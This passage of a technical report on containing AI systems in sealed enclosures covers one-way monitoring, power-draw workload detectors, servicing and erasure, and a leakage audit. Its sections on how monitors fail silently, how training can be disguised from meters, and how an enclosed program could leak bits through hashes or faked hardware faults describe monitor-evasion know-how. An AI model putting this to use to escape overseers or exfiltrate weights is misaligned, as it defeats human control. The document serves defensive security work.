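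Present-day language models already have much of this information before anyone encloses them. Chalmers warned that an advanced AI with access to human texts could model human psychology without communicating with anybody, and developers now train models on vast amounts of such text. The reply to Marius says that a model trained on the internet may also know how any published inspection tool works. A laboratory can still withhold particulars, such as who the overseers are, which alarms they have installed and what today's date is.

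Experts disagree about how much an AI could infer from small amounts of data. According to Babcock and colleagues, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could work out much about the world from very little data, while Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that acquiring knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. Babcock and colleagues found no theory good enough to settle the matter in practice, so a cautious designer should assume that an AI could infer a lot from very little.

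The surest way to close the return path during a run is to switch the computer off before anyone reads its report, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do with their counterfactual oracle. If operators load every question in advance, no reaction can reach the system while it is running. Each follow-up question then needs another run, so ten questions that each depend on the previous answer take ten runs.

Cohen's room allows a conversation instead. An operator who typed 40 words a minute for eight hours would send the machine over 400,000 bits. But the operator is sealed in with the machine, so they can tell it about their own reactions and anything they knew when the door closed, not about anything that has happened outside since.

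## Choosing the instruments that watch

Overseers can keep their reactions from reaching an enclosed system by watching it over a one-way path. The table compares four such paths, with settings a small laboratory might choose.

| Instrument | Setting | Most it can leak | What overseers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | An ordinary 1 Gbit/s link | 1 Gbit/s | Complete logs |
| Screen behind a window | 24 lines of 80 characters, changing once a minute | 224 bit/s | Samples of the system's text |
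| Fixed-format report | 32 bits an hour | 0.009 bit/s | A few chosen measurements |
| Analyser inside the boundary | One verdict an hour | 0.0003 bit/s | An alarm for faults that somebody defined beforehand |

### Data diodes

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at the inside end and only a light detector at the outside end. Nobody can send data in through the fibre, even by taking over the computer that receives the logs.

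The diode does not limit how much data leaves. At 1 Gbit/s, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model would cross in under ten minutes. A slower light source would reduce that rate. The full transcript in the earlier example needs 280 bit/s, so a source limited to 600 bit/s could send every line twice. A separate circuit has to set the limit, because the enclosed computer may be able to change one set in software.

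Sending everything twice is useful because the receiver can't ask for lost data to be resent. The sender should also number its records so that readers notice gaps. Diodes often fail when an engineer gets tired of the gaps and adds a return cable for acknowledgements. A laboratory can make the same mistake by connecting two diodes, one for outgoing logs and one for incoming files, to the same outside computer, which creates an ordinary two-way connection.

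### A screen behind a window

Logs that leave through a diode arrive on an outside computer, and a malformed entry could exploit a fault in the program that displays them. A person can read text on a screen inside the enclosure without relying on any outside software.

An ordinary high-definition screen can display about 3 Gbit/s, and a camera at the window could record much of it. The text display in the table shows 1,920 characters of 7 bits each and updates once a minute, which gives 13,440 bits a minute. The display's own circuit should fix the shapes of the letters, the brightness and the moment of each update, because a computer that controlled individual pixels could hide data in shades too faint for a reader to notice.

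The window is also a hole in the metal shield. Builders can use glass with a fine metal mesh or a conductive coating, joined to the wall all the way round. Light also passes inwards, so builders should remove any camera or light sensor from the equipment inside. Anyone using the viewing room should leave their phone outside.

### Reports in a fixed format

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends enforced formats, rate limits and quotas for data leaving a server that runs a model. In an enclosure, an hourly report might have eight fields, such as the temperature or the stage of the task, each with 16 possible values. Each report could then carry 32 bits, so an eight-hour session could leak 256 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. With only two fields, the session could leak at most 64 bits, and a thief would still have to guess the other 192.

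A small device at the boundary has to enforce the format. If it only checks each message and forwards it, hidden data can pass through in unused space or in a checksum. A safer device reads the field values, discards the original and writes a new message from those values, timed by its own clock.

The same paper suggests a "one-in-one-out" policy, in which every message that leaves must match a request that came in. Someone outside would then have to keep asking for stolen data. The policy suits an enclosure that answers questions, but it needs an inbound link and doesn't limit the length of an answer, so a single long reply could contain the whole key.

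### An analyser inside the boundary

The most detailed plan for an analyser that passes out only a verdict comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI that invites engineers to point out its mistakes. It concerns two rival states, one of which owns a data centre that the other wants to check:

1. Devices on the network cables record the traffic. They send the checking state only signed hashes, which are short fingerprints of the records, and the owner keeps the full records.
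2. The checking state picks some records at random.
3. The owner loads those records into an air-gapped room, where computers confirm that they match the hashes and examine the work, for instance by running it again.
4. The room releases a result in a format that both states agreed beforehand.

Harack and colleagues propose a similar division, with narrow-purpose devices in each data centre and a separate, jointly verified data centre for the confidential checks.

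Cankaya separates the powerful computers that repeat the work from the small devices that compare hashes and control what leaves. Only the small devices have to be trustworthy, and several from different suppliers can check each other's results. An enclosure's designer can copy this arrangement but should keep the hashes inside, because a program could use them to send information out. A typical hash has 256 bits, and a program that can try a million slight variations of a record can choose the values of about 20 of those bits.

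Since overseers can't trust the verdicts of a corrupted analyser, it needs as much care as the boundary:

- **Updates.** A detector written for one model may not work on the next. A one-gigabyte update brings 8 billion bits into the enclosure, and whoever wrote it can change what a "pass" means.
- **Repairs.** A dead analyser and a satisfied one are equally silent if the only signal is an alarm. Requiring a positive "pass" every hour reveals the fault without adding to the one bit already counted, provided that a missing report counts as an alarm.
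- **Spares.** Two analysers with separate outputs double the leak. A simple circuit inside can combine them, so that an alarm from either one produces the same outside signal.

### Meters that show what kind of work is running

Overseers can learn something about a computer's workload from its power use without adding a data link. Several studies from 2026 tested how much overseers could learn this way, mainly to help inspectors find secret training.

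*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to disguise training and improved the detector. Their method needs hardware that stops the operator from falsifying the readings, and in an enclosure it would also need a data link to carry them.

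An outside current probe avoids both problems. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is easiest to recognise when the program updates the model's weights, because memory speed limits this step and power dips briefly. The disguise that was hardest to detect scattered small updates among ordinary use of a model, and they added a rule that looks for the dip.

The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different. This suits an enclosure, whose owner should know what the machine is meant to be doing. The detector examines overlapping five-second recordings of the current and raises an alarm when it flags three out of five. It found all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among permitted work on a test day, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 8.8 hours of permitted work,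 it raised one false alarm.

| Study | Source of readings | Main result | Against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one accelerator's cable | 97% accuracy | Caught the hardest disguise 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current in one accelerator's cable | Found all 188 hidden bursts | Flagged at least 99.9% of recordings |
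| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole data centre | Found at least 96% of undisguised runs | Caught 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Kimpson used a single accelerator and a model of only 168 million parameters, and his disguises did not adapt to the detector. In the data-centre simulations, the best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. Small training experiments suggested that training this way would take 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

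A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the worst-case bound on hidden work was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. An actual schedule hid at least 41 per cent. Letting the inspector rerun the declared work, along with other restrictions, lowered the bound to 5.9 per cent.

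None of these studies assessed whether a model's answers were honest or dangerous. For an enclosure, a meter is most useful for showing that a machine meant only to answer questions has started training.

### How a monitor can fail without warning

Kimpson's detector depends on its recordings of permitted work. When he left out recordings of one permitted activity, reading prompts, the detector flagged all prompt reading, a fault operators would notice at once.

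Other faults produced no warning. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 recordings of permitted work, so that about 5 per cent of them would exceed it. Adding 18 recordings of training to these raised the threshold enough for the detector to miss one kind of hidden training completely. The detector also gave fewer false alarms, so it would have seemed to its operators to be working better.

Testing the detector on known training would not have exposed this fault, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of plain training. The test has to resemble the hidden work that overseers fear. Operators should likewise test an analyser that reads text or activations by regularly feeding it examples that ought to set off the alarm, including subtle ones.

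They should also make the reference recordings themselves, with fixed inputs, before the enclosed system controls any of its own work. The recordings should cover several days. In one of Kimpson's checks, a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work when it ran on other days.

### Why flattening the power blinds the meter

Kimpson and colleagues need a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. A large enough energy store would hide the rhythm of training from such a meter without slowing the training.

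Inspectors would regard such a store as a way to cheat, but an enclosure may need one. To keep monitoring the work, Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter to a point between the store and the accelerators, or measuring the current into and out of the store. Both places are inside an enclosure's boundary, so the meter becomes one of the analyser's instruments and its readings must also stay inside.

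A second meter outside can check the flattening. It should show a constant draw, and any pattern means the store or the dummy load has failed.

A heat meter on the rack's cooling water is too slow to show what kind of work is running, because the 10 m³ tank shrinks a once-a-second temperature swing about 20,000-fold, to less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. But the heat meter can check the electricity meter. If the tank ends the day within 5 °C of its starting temperature, the day's average heat output and power input should agree within about 2 per cent. A larger excess of heat suggests that somebody has connected another power cable.

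### The reader as a channel

A person who watches the system can also carry information out. In 2019 the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bit/s on average. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that deliberate behaviour, such as typing or playing a game, runs at about 10 bit/s. The estimates count different things, so a cautious designer should use the higher one.

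| | At 39 bit/s | At 10 bit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Total in an eight-hour shift | 1.1 million bits | 288,000 bits |
| Time to pass on a 256-bit key | 7 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Time to pass on a 70-billion-parameter model at 1.15 bits per weight, working one shift a day | 196 years | 766 years |

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes the same distinction between a large model's weights, which are impossible to memorise or pass on by speech, and algorithms and ideas, which are not. A reader without notes will forget most of what they saw during a shift, but could still memorise a key. Cryptocurrency owners often write a 256-bit key as 24 ordinary words, which most people could learn in an afternoon.

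The overseers can limit the official report to 20 bits a shift by having the reader fill in a form with twenty yes-or-no questions, but this doesn't limit what the reader remembers or tells somebody later. A reader with a phone could photograph more text in a minute than they could dictate in an hour.

### Outbound limits in practice

Commercial developers use outbound limits mainly to protect weights. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic listed "egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing data, among the security measures it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. According to a copy of the announcement kept by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become so low that thieves would struggle to remove the weights before being noticed, even if they had broken into many of its systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* still described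 the company as using this method in November 2025.

A company with many customers can't set the limit on outgoing data very low. With a limit of about 3.1 Mbit/s, stealing a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight would take thirty days. That limit leaves room for 11,000 simultaneous transcripts, each at 1,000 tokens a minute. But if thieves could compress the weights to 1.15 bits each, they would need just over four days.

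*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests compressing the answers as well, since text usually shrinks much more than weights do. For the most capable models, it proposes a stricter arrangement in which a weaker model outside writes the answer and asks the stronger, enclosed model a limited number of questions. Ten yes-or-no replies would carry 10 bits, while a 500-token answer could carry 8,500. This is a good way to use an enclosed model but a poor way to observe it, because the overseers mostly read the weaker model's words.

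A cap also has to cover data that leaves by other means. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, transfers between weight stores that exceed the link's limit go on encrypted disks, so an assessor has to count the disks too.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the US research organisation RAND, describes a stricter design for data centres that run finished models. Data diodes sit between separate parts of the centre, and engineers would mathematically prove that the protocols between those parts meet their specification. RAND says that developers could build such a centre today with proven technology. Operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software makes an analyser easier to trust but harder to adapt to a new model. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot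 projects, not for general use.

### The management network

The most common mistake is to guard a narrow link carefully while a much wider one stays open for maintenance. Most servers contain a management controller, a small second computer that has its own network port and keeps running when the server is off. Technicians use it to remotely restart the server, read its sensors, view its screen and install firmware.

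Such a port often runs at 1 Gbit/s, 3.6 million times the rate of the transcript. A rack like the GB200 NVL72 has 18 processor trays and nine network switch trays, each with its own controller. IAPS lists these management networks among the routes thieves could use to steal model weights.

Security equipment can create the same problem. A camera that monitors the rack may send several megabits of video a second to a guard's desk, including a view of the rack's indicator lamps. Cankaya would limit the sensors that monitor a building to a single alarm signal. He would also give the data centre's owner a copy of everything the network recorders send out, so that the owner can recompute the hashes and spot anything extra.

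The safest management network stays entirely inside the enclosure. A controller there can handle routine faults and report through the same fixed-format messages as everything else. An outside switch that cuts the power is enough for emergencies.

An assessor can look for forgotten paths with a few simple checks:

- Ask the operators to show every screen and phone app they use, and trace each reading back to its cable. A value that isn't in the agreed format must have come by another path.
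- Shut down the main computer but leave its standby power on. Any network port that still shows a light probably belongs to a management controller.
- Ask how the last firmware update got in and who last restarted the machine. "From home" is a bad answer.
- Try to exceed the outbound cap from the inside, and try to send data backwards through the diode.
- Record all outgoing traffic for a week. Hourly reports of 32 bits should add up to 5,376 bits plus a fixed allowance for packaging, and anything more needs an explanation.

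## Servicing: how often the enclosure opens and what crosses

A controller inside the enclosure can restart a crashed machine, but somebody has to open the door to replace a dead one. A terabyte drive in a technician's pocket holds as much data as a 5 kbit/s leak would carry out in fifty years. An owner therefore needs to know how often the door must open and to control what passes through it.

### How often a machine needs hands

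Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 accelerators in 2024. Training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, according to notes by the engineer Glenn Lockwood. Meta had planned 47 of the interruptions, some to update hardware or firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected. At the same rate, a group of 72 accelerators would be interrupted about once a month.

Two newer records give similar figures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later job at Meta. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the AI cluster software company Lablup, covers Nvidia's B200 chips, which are from the same generation as those in the rack case.

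| Record | Accelerators | Unexpected failures | Same rate on 72 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | One every 29 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | One every 48 days, with eight accelerators per server |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 in 55 days | One every 23 days |

Most of these failures don't require anyone to touch the hardware. Ten of Lablup's 17 came with error codes for which Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the chip or rebooting the server, and a controller inside the enclosure can do all three. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large training run in which 89 of 99 recorded failures resolved automatically. But automatic recovery can mean only that the software moved the job to a healthy machine, in which case somebody still has to fix the broken one.

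Restarting a faulty machine may also only postpone a maintenance visit. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for over half of the times a job had to run without a particular server. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines, and some of those investigations took days. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again, even after repair. No one can spend days diagnosing a machine inside a sealed enclosure, so the controller should permanently switch off any machine that keeps failing.

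The number of accelerators that need replacing is harder to estimate. Faults in accelerators and their memory caused 220 of the Llama interruptions. If each fault had required a new accelerator, about 9 per cent of the accelerators would have been replaced in a year. The same kinds of fault in the later Meta job give a rate of about 3 per cent. At these rates, the rack case would lose two to seven accelerators a year.

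Other parts fail too. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are the share of servers that fail, the rack's 18 compute trays would have between four and eleven hardware faults a year. Network links add few failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes a rate of 0.057 per cent a month at Alibaba, or about one failure every two years across 72 links.

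The same paper reports that memory errors occurred 3.2 times as often on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, so a failure rate from one generation of chips may not hold for the next. Manufacturers' figures are no more reliable. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites several studies that found disks and memory chips failing much more often than specified.

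In the small case, a single accelerator would last 11 to 30 years on average at these rates. A fan or disk will probably fail first, and the operator can replace it between sessions.

### How long the rack can stay shut

Suppose the rack starts with N working accelerators and its owner needs at least K. If a fraction λ of them fails each year, the average time before too few remain is

T = (1/λ) × (1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/K)

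Each term is the average wait for one more failure. The waits grow slightly longer because fewer accelerators are left to fail. The formula assumes that idle spares fail as often as working ones. For the rack's 72 accelerators it gives:

| Spares | Accelerators needed | At 3% a year | At 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 5.6 months | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 68 | 2.4 years | 9.5 months |
| 8 | 64 | 4.4 years | 18 months |
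| 16 | 56 | 8.9 years | 3 years |

These are averages, and some racks will run short of spares much sooner. An owner with eight spares who wants a 95 per cent chance that they last until the next visit should schedule it within 28 months at the lower failure rate, or within nine months at the higher rate.

How the accelerators are mounted matters as much as the number of spares. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a rack like this one, with four accelerators in each compute tray. If every fault disables a whole tray, eight spares amount to only two trays, and the average life falls by two thirds, to about 18 months or six months. The specification should therefore require that when one accelerator in a tray fails, the other three keep working.

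New hardware should also run at full load for a few months before anyone seals it in, because problems that appear in that time are much easier to fix while the enclosure is open. *SIGMA* (2025) reports on a cluster of roughly 2,000 accelerators of a new type, where the longest run of a large job without a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July.

The formula leaves out pumps, power supplies, network switches and coolant leaks. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list, but in a sealed rack a bad leak could end the run. An owner could get a more detailed estimate from a simulator such as *AIReSim* (2026), which calculates how many spare servers a large cluster needs for a given failure rate and repair time.

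### Sealed computers under the sea

The best evidence on sealed servers comes from Project Natick, the container that Microsoft left on the seabed off Orkney. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* says that six of the 855 servers there failed in 25 months and eight days. Eight of the 135 servers that ran on land for comparison failed. Microsoft gives the number on the seabed as 864, but with either count the failure rate was about one-eighth of the rate on land. With only 14 failures in total, the true rate on land could be anywhere from about three to about thirty times the rate on the seabed.

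Microsoft's engineers suspected that the main causes were the container's dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people to bump into the equipment. Both conditions could be reproduced in the rack case, though technicians would have to let fresh air in before entering. The small case can't use nitrogen because its operator has to breathe.

Natick's failure rate isn't suitable for the formula above. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that the container held no AI accelerators. Its 12 racks drew 240 kW in total, so each used less than a sixth of the power of the rack case.

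Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that Project Natick was over. Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's data centres, told DCD that the project had worked but that she was not building any more underwater data centres. Teague and colleagues say the widely suggested reason is the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* reports that technicians already complain about servicing servers in tanks of liquid on land.

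Microsoft had planned to leave failed servers switched off and replace all the servers about every five years. New accelerators now appear every 12 to 18 months, according to Teague and colleagues, so an owner may open a sealed rack to replace outdated hardware long before the rack runs out of spares.

Chinese companies have continued to develop underwater data centers. Highlander put its first commercial module on the seabed off Hainan in 2023 and added a second, with about 400 servers, in February 2025. In *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China*, Canakci (2026) reports that another site, off Shanghai, began full commercial operation in May 2026. Teague and colleagues put its load that month at 2.3 MW of a planned 24 MW and note that it is not completely under water.

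The Shanghai site is closer to an AI enclosure than Natick was because, according to Antena 3's *China a activat primul centru de date subacvatic din lume*, it contains accelerators for developing language models. The operators depend on sealed modules, remote monitoring and spare equipment because replacing failed parts is difficult. A few years of failure records from this site would be far more useful to an enclosure's designer than Natick's.

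Teague and colleagues also considered training on 100,000 accelerators under water. They found power and cooling manageable but thought maintenance would be a severe obstacle. Technicians in large clusters constantly unplug network connectors or clean optical fibres, and nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in optical links. A single enclosed rack avoids most of this work because its 72 accelerators communicate over links inside the rack.

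### What crosses at a visit

ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's page, lists 144 drive bays in a 72-accelerator rack, or eight per compute tray. The table assumes a 4-terabyte drive in each bay.

| What crosses | Direction | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| A technician's memory | In and out | A 256-bit key or an idea, but not a large model's weights |
| A phone or diagnostic laptop | In and out | Trillions of bits |
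| A replacement part | In | Hidden storage, a transmitter or altered firmware |
| A software update of 1 GB | In | 8 billion bits |
| A removed compute tray | Out | 256 trillion bits on its drives |
| A removed circuit board with a 32 MB firmware chip | Out | 268 million bits |

The drives in one tray could hold 32 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight. If a technician removed just one terabyte drive a month, the leak would average

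8 trillion bits / 2.6 million seconds = 3.1 Mbit/s

which is about 600 times the 5 kbit/s that MIRI considers tolerable. One drive a year would still average about 250 kbit/s. Opening the door less often is therefore not enough if storage can leave each time it opens.

Software updates are hard to avoid. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a network card that a large cloud operator designed for its own servers. Two software and compatibility faults caused about 60 per cent of the card's repairs, and engineers fixed both with new firmware within ten weeks. Servers in an enclosure that stays shut for a year have to run with such faults until the next visit.

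Incoming parts need as much care as outgoing ones. IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before anyone installs them. MIRI gives the example of an undeclared hard drive, which could preserve data when inspectors believe they have wiped the machine.

### Judging an air gap by what crosses it

An air-gapped computer still exchanges data with the outside whenever somebody brings in a disk or takes one away, so a path across the gap opens from time to time. For this reason, Takashita (2026) argues in *Reachability, Not Observation* that the common check for an air gap, confirming that the computer has no network cable, is the wrong test.

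If the enclosure is open for two hours in a 720-hour month, an inspector who arrives at random times will find it shut on 359 of every 360 visits, on average. Those observations are correct, but they don't cover the two hours that matter. Takashita's example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It reached the plant's isolated network on removable media while the air gap was open.

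Takashita proposes inspecting every item as it crosses, and making crossings rarer so that there is less to inspect. An inspection at the wrong time takes just as much effort and stops nothing. For instance, scanning a memory stick for viruses on Monday doesn't help if the technician uses it elsewhere on Tuesday and brings it into the enclosure on Wednesday. The owner can at least choose when the crossings happen.

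Takashita reasons about air gaps but did not test the argument on a real one. Takashita also counts paths without considering their capacity, so a screwdriver and a terabyte drive each count as one. An owner needs a list of everything that crosses and an estimate of how many bits each item can carry.

### Visits on fixed dates

If technicians come whenever something breaks, a program inside the enclosure can send a message by causing a visit. It can make a healthy accelerator look faulty, for example by making it hang. Choosing which of 30 days the technicians come can send nearly 5 bits, and choosing which of 72 accelerators seems to have failed adds about 6 more.

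Fixed dates remove the first of these signals and let technicians deal with several faults at once. With eight spares and a 3 per cent failure rate, the rack can almost certainly go a year between visits. At 9 per cent, it has about a one-in-six chance of running short of spares within the year. Its owner must then either let it run with fewer accelerators or visit more often.

Emergency visits undermine the rule, and they show up in the door's log. If the failure rate implies an average of two emergencies a year, six or more in one year should happen by chance only about once in sixty years, so a year like that deserves an investigation. The log should come from a sensor that the enclosed computer can't control.

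### Parts that go in and never come out

The simplest way to stop data leaving on old parts is to leave the parts inside. Technicians unplug a failed tray, put it on a shelf in the enclosure and fit a new one. They can also keep a set of tools inside permanently.

Replacing a whole tray for each failed accelerator is expensive. Over five years, technicians would remove between 11 and 32 trays from the rack, many with three accelerators that still work. MIRI assumes a price of $4 million per rack, or roughly $220,000 per tray.

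An owner protecting only a large model's weights can save much of this money by keeping the drives and returning the rest of the tray to the maker. Even compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model would fill about 300 firmware chips of 32 MB each. But one of those chips could hold a million copies of a 256-bit key, so an owner protecting a key should keep the whole tray.

The pressure to break this rule usually comes from outside. A manufacturer may want a faulty part back before it honours a warranty, or may be the only one able to repair it. In the *SIGMA* cluster, the main delay in repairs was waiting for an outside company to service the accelerators. A technician who wants to get the rack working again may agree to send one tray back as an exception. The owner can detect this by recording the serial number of every part that enters and checking at each visit that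 all are still there.

### Erasing before the door opens

FIPS 140 requires a security module to erase its keys when somebody opens it, and an enclosure can likewise erase everything it stores. The controller stops the computer, overwrites the drives and cuts the power. Overwriting a 4-terabyte drive at 3 gigabytes a second takes about 22 minutes, and the rack can erase all its drives at once. Ordinary working memory loses its contents within minutes of the power being cut. Technicians then reload the firmware from a trusted copy.

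Erasing fails on the parts that technicians are most likely to remove. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that left drives read-only. The data on such a drive may still be readable, but it can't be overwritten. Solid-state drives also have spare storage areas that ordinary overwriting doesn't reach.

Encryption helps with both problems. If the drive has only ever stored encrypted data, destroying the key makes all its data unreadable, including whatever is in the spare areas. The owner has to keep the key outside the drive, in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Any drive that stored unencrypted data and no longer accepts commands should stay inside the enclosure or be shredded there.

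To test the procedure, the owner can write a known pattern to every drive before the erasure and search for it afterwards. Finding the pattern shows that the procedure failed, but not finding it is weaker evidence that the procedure worked, because nobody will search a drive they don't know about. The erasure also destroys any record of how the AI system behaved, so researchers have to decide beforehand which results to send out through the intended channels.

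### Working in pairs

Erasing everything first also limits what technicians can learn, because there is no data left to memorise. They could still bring in a device or pocket a part. MIRI suggests unannounced inspections by teams from several organisations whose members watch one another. An owner can apply the same idea to maintenance by never letting anyone work inside alone.

Two people who have worked together for years may stop watching each other. One may also lack the training to recognise what the other is doing. If both work for the same contractor, one bribe or order to the contractor may reach both. The owner should choose the pair shortly before the visit, from different employers if possible.

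The owner can measure how reliably technicians report each other by occasionally asking one to carry a dummy drive out of the enclosure. If the partner reports it in only five of ten trials, a real thief would have about an even chance of getting past the partner.

### Inspecting a sample

Some replacement parts are too numerous to check individually, and a thorough check may destroy the part. MIRI therefore proposes checking a random sample. The formula for testing a hall of enclosures, P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, works for parts too, with p as the share of flawed parts and n as the number checked. For a flaw rate of 5 per cent, 60 checks give

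1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about a 95 per cent chance. For a flaw rate of 1 per cent, inspectors need about 300 checks to reach the same probability.

The formula assumes that a check never misses a flaw. If inspectors notice only half of the flawed parts they examine, 60 checks have a 78 per cent chance of finding one instead of 95. How much they notice depends on how closely they look:

- A visual inspection costs little and can cover most of the equipment. It catches obvious problems, such as a leaking shield.
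- Opening a server takes it out of service for a while, but reveals additions such as an undeclared drive.
- An X-ray can reveal differences between a part and a known good one. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for this kind of examination.
- Taking a part completely to pieces gives the best chance of finding a well-hidden device. MIRI estimates that doing this to ten racks would disassemble or destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and is unsure whether even this would favour the inspectors.

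Checking a sample of parts helps an enclosure's owner less than it helps treaty inspectors, since one altered power supply may be enough to create a leak. If a warehouse holds 500 power supplies and one is altered, checking 60 gives only a 12 per cent chance of finding it. For an order of eight spare trays, X-raying all eight is a better use of the budget than dismantling one.

The owner can also make tampering harder to target. If staff pick parts at random from a distributor's ordinary stock, an attacker doesn't know which unit will end up in the enclosure and has to alter many of them, which raises p and makes sampling more effective. Once a part has passed inspection, it needs protection until it is installed. MIRI suggests sealing small electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and recording the particles' pattern, because cutting into the resin would disturb it. The seal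 doesn't reveal tampering that happened before the resin set.

Inspectors need regular testing, just as an analyser does, so the owner should put a few altered parts into the batches without telling them. The share they catch is the detection rate to use in the formula. The owner has to remove and account for every altered part before anything goes into the enclosure.

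## Adding up the openings: a worked audit

Each opening has its own defences, but one leakage limit covers them all. To judge the rack case, an auditor lists every opening, estimates how much each can still leak with its defences in place, and compares the total with the limit.

Suppose the rack holds a trillion-parameter model whose weights must stay inside for ten years. If thieves can compress the weights to 1.15 bits each, the limit on leakage is 3,600 bit/s, as calculated earlier. The owner inspected the hardware before sealing it and found only stock parts. Overseers read everything the model writes, and technicians open the door once a year.

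### The rack case, opening by opening

| Opening | Untreated | Measure | What is left | Evidence for what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management ports | 27 Gbit/s | Keep the network inside | Nothing | A count of ports and cables |
| Log link | 1 Gbit/s | Data diode with a 600 bit/s light source | 600 bit/s | A circuit the owner can test |
| Servicing | 8 Mbit/s | Erasure, old parts stay inside, technicians work in pairs | 2,500 bit/s on average | An assumed chance of theft |
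| Power, eight cables | 1 kbit/s from software | Filters, added noise with a monitor, dummy load | 240 bit/s | Calculation. Nobody has shown the noise method on a high-voltage cable |
| Slow magnetic fields | 2 kbit/s | Locked corridor 6 m wide | 65 bit/s | Calculation |
| Radio | 100 kbit/s | Steel on all six sides, 100 dB | 10 bit/s | Calculation from a legal limit on emissions |
| Water temperature | 5 bit/s | Stirred 10 m³ tank, dummy load | 5 bits a day | Calculation |
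| Fans | 15 bits a minute | Fixed speed, no duct | Almost nothing | Inference from the fixed speed |
| Sound and voltage in the coolant, vibration in the floor | 18 kbit/s to several Mbit/s, with planted transmitters | Falling water, rubber hoses, vibration mounts | Unknown | None |
| **Total** | **28 Gbit/s** | | **About 3,400 bit/s** | |

Untreated, the rack could send out the whole model, uncompressed, in under five minutes.

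The servicing figure is the least certain. If technicians carried out one compute tray a year with its drives, 256 trillion bits would leave, an average of 8 Mbit/s. With the measures in the table, the main danger is that somebody smuggles out a drive nobody knew about. The table assumes one chance in a hundred per visit that a terabyte leaves this way:

0.01 × 8 trillion bits / 31.5 million seconds = 2,500 bit/s

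That could mean a one-in-ten chance that a technician tries it and a one-in-ten chance that the partner misses it. If partners reported the dummy drive in each of 29 trials, the owner could be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than one in ten, but no trial can measure how likely a technician is to try.

The magnetic figure assumes a signal 30 dB above the noise at 1.5 metres. Keeping receivers 6 metres away reduces that signal by 36 dB. The radio figure assumes that each of the rack's 27 trays radiates as much as US rules allow a home computer. The untreated temperature figure is for an observer who reads the water temperature once a second with an error of 0.05 °C.

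The total leaves out the row marked "unknown". A sender using that route would need a planted transmitter, which the inspection should have found. If the inspection missed one and the water gap also failed, that row alone could reach five times the limit.

### Why the widest opening comes first

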